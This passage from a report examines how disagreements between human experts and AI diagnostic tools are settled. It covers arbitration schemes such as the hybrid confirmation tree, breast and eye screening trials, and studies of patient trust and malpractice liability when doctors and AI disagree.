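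| The AI's answer stands | 100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| Act if either says yes | 20 | 2,520 | 7,460 |
| Act only if both say yes | 280 | 180 | 9,540 |
| A second person breaks ties | 72 | 648 | 9,280 |

Acting only when both the person and the AI say yes gets the most answers right, but only because few cases call for action. It misses 280 of the 1,000 cases that do, which would be unacceptable in cancer screening. Acting when either says yes misses only 20. Compared with using a tie-breaker, this catches 52 more cases but raises 1,872 more false alarms, so it makes sense only if a miss is at least 36 times as harmful as a false alarm.

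Letting the AI settle disagreements can also mean giving it a veto. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* estimated the effect of letting an AI cancel recalls that radiologists had already decided on. Even a veto limited to findings with the lowest risk scores would have prevented 30% of the false-positive recalls, but it would have reduced the share of malignant findings that led to a recall from 96.7% to 91.1%.

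### When there is no time to ask anyone

A tie-breaker can't help when there is no time to consult one. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew's automatic collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they obeyed him. The other crew's system instructed them to descend, and they did. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

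International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This is the same conflict between a person and a machine, although the system isn't an AI in the modern sense. A fixed priority is particularly valuable here because the systems on two converging aircraft coordinate their instructions, so each crew's safety depends on the other crew following the same rule.

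### The hybrid confirmation tree

Most of the decisions in this report allow time for another opinion. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed the simple form of arbitration introduced earlier, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person settles any disagreement.

Let p be the chance that each person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If errors are independent, the tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

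- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability pa.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability p(1 − a)p.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − p)ap.

In the running example, these add up to 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 92.8%, or 9,280 right answers. The first person judges every case, and the second judges only the disagreements:

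human judgements per case = 1 + p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a = 1 + 0.08 + 0.18 = 1.26

The 10,000 cases therefore take 12,600 human judgements. The natural alternative is a vote among three people, in which the third judges a case only if the first two disagree. That vote gets 8,960 cases right and takes 23,200 human judgements, so the tree is more accurate and needs 46% fewer human judgements.

Rearranging the formulas shows where the advantage comes from:

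accuracy of the tree = p² + 2p(1 − p) × a

accuracy of three people = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p

If the two people would give the same answer, that is the final answer regardless of the AI's. The AI affects the result only when they would disagree, which happens in 32% of cases here. The tree is therefore more accurate than a three-person vote whenever the AI is more accurate than a person, and each additional percentage point of AI accuracy adds 0.32 points to the tree's accuracy.

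Beating the AI alone is harder for the tree, which departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject it. Each person has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If errors are independent, two people who agree have combined odds of 16 to 1, compared with the AI's 9 to 1, and a tree with these two people would beat any AI that is less than about 94% accurate.

### How the tree did on real answers

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets with both human and AI answers. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the recorded answers of different pairs of people and compared the result with a vote among three people.

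| Task | Cases | People | Tree's gain over three people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | 7.9 |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 online participants | 2.3 |
| Political forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | 10.4 |
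| Political forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | 4.5 |

The tree also needed between 28% and 44% fewer human judgements, and was more accurate than even a vote among 15 people. These results use the AI threshold that made the tree most accurate. That could have exaggerated the gains, but they remained stable when the researchers chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

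The gain over people is unsurprising, because the AI was more accurate than the average person on all six tasks. But the tree was less accurate than the AI alone on every task, even rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the participants. The AI for that task was a basic statistical model that used just a defendant's age and number of previous crimes.

The likely reason is that the independence assumption does not hold. People's answers agreed with one another more than expected by chance, and on five of the six tasks they were closer to each other than to the AI's. When two people both reject the AI's answer, they may be making the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 16 to 1.

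In the group's earlier simulation, the second person was right in 47% of disagreements where the AI was wrong and 71% where it was right. At those rates, the second person in the running example would correct the AI in 376 of the 800 disagreements where it is wrong, but would overturn its correct answer in 522 of the 1,800 where it is right. The tree would then get 8,854 cases right, 146 fewer than the AI.

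That is still about 400 more than the 8,452 the first person would get right by deciding alone after seeing the AI's advice. The improvement takes 2,600 more human judgements, or between six and seven for each extra right answer.

### Why keep a person in the decision?

If the AI alone is more accurate, an organisation needs another reason to use the tree, and Berger and colleagues offer several. People often want a human to make decisions with serious personal or ethical consequences, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act can require human oversight. AI systems also fail in unexpected ways. Under the tree, every final answer has been reached independently by at least one person, which is a stronger form of approval than signing off a recommendation already on the screen.

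The tree limits the damage from unexpected failures. If a software fault reduced the AI's accuracy in the example from 90% to 60%, an organisation that always followed the AI would lose 30 percentage points of accuracy. If errors were independent, the tree would lose about 10, falling from 92.8% to 83.2%. Disagreements would also rise from 2,600 to 4,400, which someone would probably notice.

So the tree helps protect against AI failures. At the more realistic error rates above, it lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points while the AI works properly, and it requires additional human judgements. That tradeoff seems reasonable for an AI that is new or likely to meet unfamiliar cases, but harder to justify for one with a long and closely monitored record. The tree can't catch mistakes that the first person and the AI share.

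### Choosing the AI's threshold

Most AIs that answer yes-or-no questions produce a probability or score, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. An organisation can adjust this threshold to control which mistakes are made, which is easier than getting people to miss fewer cancers by a set amount.

Under the tree, one person's yes is enough if the AI flags every case, but both people must say yes if it flags none. The table shows some settings in between, using a hypothetical AI and people who are right on 80% of both kinds of case. As before, 1,000 of the 10,000 cases call for action.

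| AI's setting | AI's sensitivity and specificity | Tree's sensitivity and specificity | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100%, 0% | 96%, 64% | 17,400 |
| Low threshold | 97%, 70% | 95%, 86% | 13,638 |
| Middle threshold | 90%, 90% | 93%, 93% | 12,600 |
| High threshold | 70%, 97% | 86%, 95% | 12,342 |
| Flags nothing | 0%, 100% | 64%, 96% | 12,600 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches about 22 more cases but adds 576 false alarms, or 26 for each additional case. It also creates more disagreements for the second person to settle. A vote among three people has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with no threshold to adjust. On all six of Berger and colleagues' tasks, at least one threshold gave the tree higher sensitivity and specificity than the human vote.

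A threshold that works on old cases may not work on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also describes a 2023 trial of Google's mammography AI at two London screening services, with thresholds based on images from 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers reset the thresholds after about two weeks. The trial didn't affect anyone's care, but in a live system those flags would have sent many more cases to arbitration.

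### Arbitration in British breast screening

When the two readers of a mammogram disagree, British screening services send it to a human arbitration panel. Some services also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. The national programme currently requires both readers to be human.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if Google's AI replaced the second reader. They analysed the records of 45,602 of 50,000 women from two London centres, excluding the rest mainly because the AI can't process mammograms that show implants or don't have exactly four images. For each woman, they combined the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's or the AI's.

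Twenty-two accredited readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases in pairs. Unlike the second person in Berger and colleagues' simulations, they could see the earlier opinions, including any areas the AI had marked, and they discussed each case before deciding. They also had each woman's previous mammograms, if any. The experiment therefore shows how real arbitrators respond to an AI, although their decisions did not affect patients.

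| | Two human readers | First reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before arbitration | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

After arbitration, the AI stayed within the researchers' preset limit of being no more than five points worse than a second human reader on either measure. The sensitivities look low because they are based on every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that nobody found at the original screening.

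Warren and colleagues estimate that using the AI would reduce total reading time by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes about five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, the counts in the table give a saving of 34%, which is closer to the 32% that *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated for the same AI across five services. An arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel the saving.

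The number of arbitrations rose by 53% overall. It rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every proposed recall. At some services, radiographers read mammograms but don't arbitrate, so replacing a second reader with AI could free their time while giving senior colleagues more to do.

### The early detections that arbitration lost

The figures before arbitration count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her, so they show what would happen if the more cautious answer won. Compared with that rule, arbitration in the AI group removed roughly 3,900 false alarms and about 117 correct flags, or about 33 false alarms for each correct flag. Many screening programmes would consider that a good trade-off.

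However, arbitration also removed most of the AI's main advantage, which was flagging cancers that the original screening had missed. The study included 371 such cancers, of which 136 were found between screenings and 235 at the next round three years later. At least one reader flagged 124 of them when the AI was the second reader, compared with 51 when both readers were human. After arbitration, 31 were still flagged in the AI group and 21 in the human group, which reduced the AI's lead from 73 cancers to 10.

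Simulations without real arbitrators could not have predicted this. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) combined an AI's opinions on 275,900 cases with the past decisions of human readers. If both original readers had cleared a woman and the AI flagged her, the simulation always kept the readers' decision, so it could not show the AI finding a cancer that both had missed.

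*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* made the opposite simplification by comparing detection rates before arbitration, and found that using the AI as second reader raised the rate by 17.7%. When readers arbitrated in Warren and colleagues' study, detection went from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance.

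### Why did the readers reject correct flags?

The arbitrators rejected the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were found before the next screening, and 52 were found at the next screening. The arbitrators also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, so they were right about 96% of the time when they rejected a flag.

The arbitrators had a hard task, since 8,148 of the 8,732 cases they arbitrated involved women without cancer. That doesn't make every rejection sensible, since about one in 26 of the women whose flags they rejected had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

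In many of the 93 cases, the AI correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong location. Experts had recorded where the cancer was for 84 of the women. The AI had marked only other areas in 36 of them, only the cancer in 24, and both in 20. The remaining four had several cancers, of which it had marked one. An arbitrator who dismissed a harmless spot was judging that spot correctly. Recalling the woman might not have led to the cancer, so the AI's lead in early detection was smaller than it appeared.

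False marks may also have made arbitrators doubt the correct ones. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The AI showed boxes around suspicious areas but gave no score or reason, so arbitrators couldn't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

Previous mammograms were another likely reason. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI group. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually reassuring, and the arbitrators knew that the AI had not analyzed the earlier images. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable in cases with previous images, and 12 said it flagged too many calcium deposits.

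Distrust of the AI may also have contributed. Fifteen of the 21 readers said they only "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Sossavi and colleagues had also seen second readers dismiss correct marks from an AI but not from a person.

The Swedish study mentioned earlier, in which a consensus meeting also reviewed the AI's flags, lets us compare human and AI flags in real screening. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) grouped the study's 54,991 women by whether the AI, either of the two radiologists, or some combination of them had flagged their mammograms.

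| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

Radiologists recalled a much smaller share of the women flagged only by the AI than of those flagged only by one radiologist, yet found more cancers in the AI-flagged group. The contrast was even sharper among women with two flags. Radiologists recalled women flagged by the AI and one radiologist less often than women flagged by two radiologists, but found almost seven times as many cancers in the first group.

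The high cancer rate among recalled women could mean that the radiologists undervalued the AI, or simply that they picked out its best flags and rejected the rest. Telling which is right requires follow-up to find out how many of the women whose flags were rejected had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers plan such an analysis. They also acknowledge that the AI may flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, in which case rejection need not reflect mistrust.

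Warren and colleagues suggest several changes to the AI, including comparing new images with old ones, naming the type of abnormality and showing a confidence value for each mark. These seem more promising than general training, because the readers in their study had already watched a video about the AI and worked through 100 practice cases that showed its decisions alongside the correct answers. Warren and colleagues also raise the possibility of recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. The AI would then decide a small number of cases, but this would help only if its marks in those cases were in the right place.

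### AI as a third reader

A programme that keeps both human readers could add the AI as a third. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* tested this on 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The usual consensus conference then also reviewed every case that the AI gave its highest risk score, and the conference members could see the AI's analysis.

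| | Two radiologists | With AI as third reader | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases for the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |

Finding 9.5% more cancers took more work per cancer. Each additional cancer required 86 more conference reviews and 15 more recalls, compared with about 13 reviews and 7 recalls for each cancer the radiologists found. Nine of the ten additional cancers were invasive, but all nine were of a type that tends to grow slowly, so finding them early may bring less benefit than one would expect from the count. The AI gave lower scores to 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four aggressive triple-negative cancers. That is a strong reason not to let an AI's all-clear overrule a radiologist's concern.

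The German conference also recalled a larger share of the women whom only the AI had flagged, about 17% compared with the Swedish conference's 4.6%. Yet it found cancer in 1.2% of all the women flagged only by the AI, hardly more than Sweden's 1.0%. This suggests that the Swedish radiologists may not have missed many detectable cancers by recalling so few of these women, but the evidence is weak because the two programmes used different AIs.

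The study also estimated that one radiologist and the AI would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls, compared with 105 cancers and 689 recalls for the two radiologists. The difference could be due to chance. But if the AI really does as well as a second radiologist, one radiologist and the AI could provide most of the gain from a third reader without using all three. Nobody followed up the women whom all three readers cleared, so the number of cancers that all three missed is unknown.

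The German paper describes earlier work by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist, rather than a conference, reviewed cases that only the AI had flagged. Detection still rose by 7%. In Britain, the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared several ways of adding AI. Its main approach found 10.4% more cancers than ordinary double reading, about one more per 1,000 women, without increasing recalls. Human review can therefore keep some of the AI's extra detections, although it eliminated nearly all of them in Warren and colleagues' study.

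### AI as a first reader of eye photographs

Eye screening also uses double reading. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the hybrid confirmation tree, though not under that name, on 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had labelled each photograph independently. The researchers used these labels to reconstruct what would have happened if an AI and one specialist had read each photograph first and another specialist had settled disagreements. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

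Using the AI reduced human readings by 46% to 49%, from at least two per photograph to between 1.02 and 1.11. The table compares the share of diseased eyes caught under each arrangement. The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists.

| Disease | Three specialists | AI and two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9% to 96.8% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5% to 99.4% |
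| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2% to 95.0% |

For the first two diseases, the AI did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. For macular degeneration, two of the three pairs caught significantly more disease with the AI, and the third did about as well as the specialists alone. Specificity for this disease fell from 100% to between 97.8% and just under 100%.

The choice of specialists mattered most for macular degeneration because they disagreed about it most. One found it in 7.8% of photographs and another in 17.4%, when the agreed figure was 14.2%. If the AI misses a case, the tree corrects the mistake only when both specialists find the disease, which is unlikely if one of them rarely diagnoses it. Depending on the pair, specialists corrected between 2 and 20 of the AI's 67 missed cases. They were much better at removing its false alarms, clearing between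 230 and 338 of 358.

These results probably overstate the specialists' accuracy. The same three specialists determined the correct answers by reviewing their disagreements and referring any that remained to a senior colleague. If all three initially made the same mistake, it became the "correct" answer, and an AI that avoided it would have been marked wrong. The researchers also removed photographs that the senior colleague couldn't classify, which would have been the hardest for a tie-breaker.

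As expected, lowering the AI's threshold for macular degeneration caught more cases but produced more false alarms. For one pair of specialists, moving from a setting meant to catch 95% of cases to one meant to catch 99.5% raised the tree's sensitivity from 85.4% to 94.0% and lowered its specificity from 99.2% to 96.7%. In this set of photographs, that means about 82 more cases caught and 143 more false alarms, or fewer than two false alarms for each additional case. The same change would produce more false alarms per additional case in a general screening programme, where a smaller share of people have the disease.

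## How does visible disagreement affect trust and blame?

In breast and eye screening, arbitrators usually settle disagreements without the patient hearing about them. If a patient, hospital manager or court learns that a person and an AI disagreed, it can change whom they trust and whom they hold responsible.

The decision-maker's trust in the AI, the affected person's trust in the decision-maker and the institution's trust in both can change in different directions. For example, a radiologist who has rejected a run of false alarms may trust the AI less, while a patient who finds one of those rejections in her record may lose some trust in the radiologist.

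### The decision-maker's trust in the AI

Seeing advisers disagree tends to lower people's confidence, even when the advice helps them. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, confidence on the income task fell slightly after a divided vote even though people had become more accurate.

A single AI that nobody contradicts can have the opposite effect. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to wrong AI answers nearly doubled people's confidence while making them less accurate. The experiments had no second adviser, so they didn't test whether a dissenting opinion would bring confidence back down. But losing some confidence after a disagreement may be good if people were too confident to begin with.

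People's trust ratings are only a rough guide to what they do. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, explanations made people accept more correct advice without changing their trust ratings. Ratings and behaviour matched better in a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, which Bioengineer.org covered in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026). Physicians gave advice similarly high ratings and adopted it at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human specialist. However, these averages don't show whether the physicians who gave the highest ratings also followed the advice most.

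### The patient's trust in the doctor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, tested how patients react when a doctor consults an AI in front of them. In the study, 135 American adults discussed everyday stress online with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered to ask an AI assistant called CareBot for a second opinion. CareBot either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

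When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. When it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty, which was associated with lower trust in the doctor. The university's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), instead links perceived laziness to disagreement. It is probably wrong on this point, because the paper's abstract and the team's earlier conference paper, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients’ Trust* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), both link laziness to agreement. Perhaps consulting CareBot seems unnecessary when it only repeats the doctor's recommendation.

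The effects appeared only among participants who found Dr. Alex human-like (just over half), so the experiment is weak evidence about real consultations. It was also small and covered a single conversation about a low-stakes problem, with a doctor the participants had never met. Someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years might react quite differently to an AI's objection.

The researchers suggest two ways to present a disagreement, neither of which the experiment tested. Chen would have the doctor say that one of their tools has highlighted some points worth exploring. S. Shyam Sundar, a co-author, would have the doctor point out the disagreement and explain it, for instance by saying that the AI was trained mostly on data from white, Western patients. The two suggestions conflict because Chen's wording could leave a patient unaware that the AI had disagreed.

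A larger study suggests that patients care a lot about the direction of a disagreement. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a lung scan had found a small nodule. Participants read a report and a follow-up conversation, then chose between a repeat scan in six months and immediate further testing.

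| What participants read | Chose immediate testing |
|---|---|
| Radiologist advises waiting, no AI | 37% |
| Radiologist and AI both advise waiting | 37% |
| Radiologist advises waiting, AI advises testing | 52% |
| Radiologist advises testing, AI advises waiting | 64% |

Participants had less confidence in the radiologist only when the radiologist advised less testing than the AI. They rated their agreement with that advice at 4.0 out of 6, compared with about 4.6 in each of the other groups, including the one whose radiologist advised more testing than the AI. They were also less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends.

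But the table also shows that the radiologist's advice influenced patients more than the AI's. When both advised waiting, 37% of patients chose immediate testing. That share rose by 15 percentage points when only the AI recommended testing, and by 28 points when only the radiologist did.

Participants' reactions also depended on their general attitudes to medicine. About 40% said they preferred to do everything possible, and they were especially unhappy with the radiologist who advised less than the AI. The 19% who preferred to do as little as necessary disliked the radiologist who advised more, but were not significantly more supportive of the one who advised less. In cancer screening, then, disagreement may reduce trust in a doctor mainly when the doctor advises less than the AI.

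### The institution's trust in both

Institutions show their trust mostly through their rules. Allegheny County's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation that the risk tool had labelled mandatory. Penda trusted its staff more and its tool less, since clinicians could acknowledge a red alert and carry on.

Staff who must explain every override but no acceptance also learn which choice the institution expects to defend. They may then follow the AI more often without trusting it more. The experiments described here measured trust among decision-makers and patients, not managers, so there is little evidence on how visible disagreements change an institution's confidence in either side.

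### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Axios reported in November 2026 that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The article draws on an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. The experiment had 1,334 participants, all English-speaking adults living in the United States, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

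Participants considered two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed, except the exact figure in the last row, which comes from Bettelheim.

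| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about an AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share of participants who sided with the patient rose by about 17 points when the AI had caught the bleed and fell by only about 6 when the AI had missed it too. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

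The jurors' reaction has a basis beyond prejudice in favour of machines. If an AI found the bleed, the bleed was probably visible, and the radiologist had a warning. But lawsuits make such warnings look more accurate than they are. The mammography AI at the start of this report flags about 9 women with cancer and 56 without it in every 1,000 screened. A radiologist who rejected all 65 flags would be right 56 times, but only the other nine women could sue over a missed cancer, so juries would see only cases in which the AI was right.

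Information about the AI's errors can correct some of this. Bettelheim reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as magic without such data.

Real trials could turn out differently, because jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another before they decide. Few legal precedents exist so far, so mock trials are among the best evidence on how jurors might react.

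### Following advice to avoid blame

Bernstein worries that doctors will practise "defensive medicine", ordering scans mainly to protect themselves. The threshold rule from the lung-clot example shows how this could happen. If a missed clot is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a radiologist should act on any flag with at least a 10% chance of being right. Suppose fear of a lawsuit makes the radiologist weigh a miss 1.3 times as heavily, matching the ratio between the jurors' verdicts with and without an AI (72.9% and 56%). The threshold then falls to about 8%.

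That change is small, but the radiologist also bears little of the burden of a false alarm, because the patient undergoes the extra tests and the patient or an insurer pays for them. If the radiologist also gave a false alarm only a fifth of its true weight, the threshold would fall below 2%, and the radiologist would act on many flags that they rightly believed to be false. Fear of liability may be one reason the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study came to reject fewer clot alerts.

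The same penalty could discourage doctors from asking for a second opinion at all. For a radiologist who has missed a bleed and would keep that diagnosis whatever the AI said, the jurors' figures put the chance of losing the suit at 56% without an AI, 50% if the AI agrees and 73% if it disagrees. Consulting the AI would lower the legal risk only if it missed at least 74% of the bleeds that the radiologist missed. An AI that repeated that many of the radiologist's mistakes would be of little use to the patient. The radiologist should be willing to change their mind, but a confident doctor may see only the risk of creating a record of the AI's disagreement.

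Double-checking AI results might protect both the patient and the doctor. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and his colleagues have since found that it could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk. However, doctors may not have time to do it.

### Does following the AI protect a doctor?

Bernstein's radiologists had all failed to act. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when a doctor follows an AI and the patient comes to harm. It repeated an American experiment from March 2020, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers recruited German physicians as well as ordinary Americans and Germans.

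All participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

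| AI's advice and doctor's response | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting the AI's advice to give standard care than for accepting it. A doctor who rejects this advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the AI's support for standard care makes an unusual treatment harder to defend. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, judgments did not differ significantly between doctors who accepted the advice and those who rejected it.

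The incentive to follow an AI therefore seems to depend on whether other evidence supports its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors who want to limit their liability should follow standard advice unless they firmly believe that an alternative would be much better. They have more freedom when the advice is nonstandard.

The finding about nonstandard advice is less certain for the German physicians than for the public. The researchers tested whether the ratings for accepting and rejecting such advice were close enough to count as equivalent, but only 248 physicians remained in the analysis. The interval for the difference extends to 0.67 points in favour of accepting the advice, nearly as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice, so the physicians may well have penalised rejecting nonstandard advice too.

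The analysis also left out nearly half of the American participants because they failed attention checks or didn't finish. The study used a single cancer case, in which the hospital had already adopted the AI for routine use. A doctor who followed a chatbot that the hospital had never approved might get much less sympathy.

### Who else could carry the blame?

People tend to blame the person who made the final choice, even when others chose the tool. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article cited by Bettelheim, Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers say this is because physicians appear to control how the technology is used.

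The American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, wants to spread this responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an association brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association went further that November, calling for laws to shield physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The association also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to answer for harmful errors from AI products they require people to use.

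Making hospitals responsible for tools they impose would give them a reason to check those tools carefully. The legal protection for physicians would cover a doctor who followed bad advice, but it isn't clear that it would cover one who rejected good advice. If it didn't, following the AI would become even safer for doctors, which would strengthen the incentive found in the jury experiments. A law meant to preserve doctors' judgement would need to protect reasonable overrides as well.

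### Should a doctor have to ask a colleague?

Consulting a colleague is a natural compromise if a doctor shouldn't simply defer to an AI and overriding it alone is risky. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue for making this a duty through a "rule of disagreement", which requires another physician's opinion whenever an AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge.

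The argument starts from how doctors consult one another. A colleague's agreement gives the physician in charge no new reason to suspect a mistake, but after a disagreement the physician must justify either keeping the original diagnosis or giving it up. Two doctors can do this by comparing their reasons. An opaque AI can't take part in that exchange, so the physician should turn to someone who can.

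This procedure is much the same as the hybrid confirmation tree, which was less accurate than the AI alone in Berger and colleagues' tests. But Kempt and Nagel base their argument on responsibility, so it could still hold despite that result if patients are owed a decision that a person can explain.

The rule could make it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree. A busy doctor could look at the AI's diagnosis first and then find reasons for it, to avoid calling anyone. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge this risk and propose both software that responds only after the physician has given a diagnosis and an appeal to physicians' ethics. The software seems more dependable, especially if doctors already lean towards agreement for fear of a lawsuit.

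### Does agreement need a justification too?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement, like disagreement, calls for a justification. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Until they compare reasons, neither knows how much weight to give the other's agreement. A doctor who agrees with an opaque AI has the same problem, but cannot compare reasons with it.

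Jongsma and Sand conclude that a rule requiring a second physician when the first disagrees with an AI must also require one when they agree. Every case would then need two physicians and an AI, which would take more time than working without the AI. They regard this as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

Agreement does prove less than it seems to when errors are correlated, but needing a justification doesn't quite imply needing a second physician. A doctor who reached a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can justify it with the reasons they already had. If they treat the AI's agreement as no evidence at all, they are in the same position as a doctor working alone, who isn't expected to consult a colleague about every patient. The objection has more force against doctors who use the AI's agreement to settle their own doubts.

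There is also a practical reason to treat agreement and disagreement differently. In the 10,000-case example with independent errors, the person and the AI agree on 7,400 cases and are wrong on 200 of them, so another doctor would have to review an average of 37 agreed cases to find each mistake. With 600 shared errors, the doctor would have to review about 14. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is always wrong. If colleagues' time is limited, it is therefore better spent on disagreements, as long as nobody assumes that the agreed cases are all correct.

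### Should every disagreement be settled?

*Agree to disagree* challenged where the duty to consult should stop. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026), a later paper by the same two philosophers and a colleague, questions whether any single rule could work. Its hypothetical case is a stable 75-year-old patient with a small lung clot, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Dr. Parker, knows that the patient is afraid of bleeding and prefers to monitor the clot without treatment.

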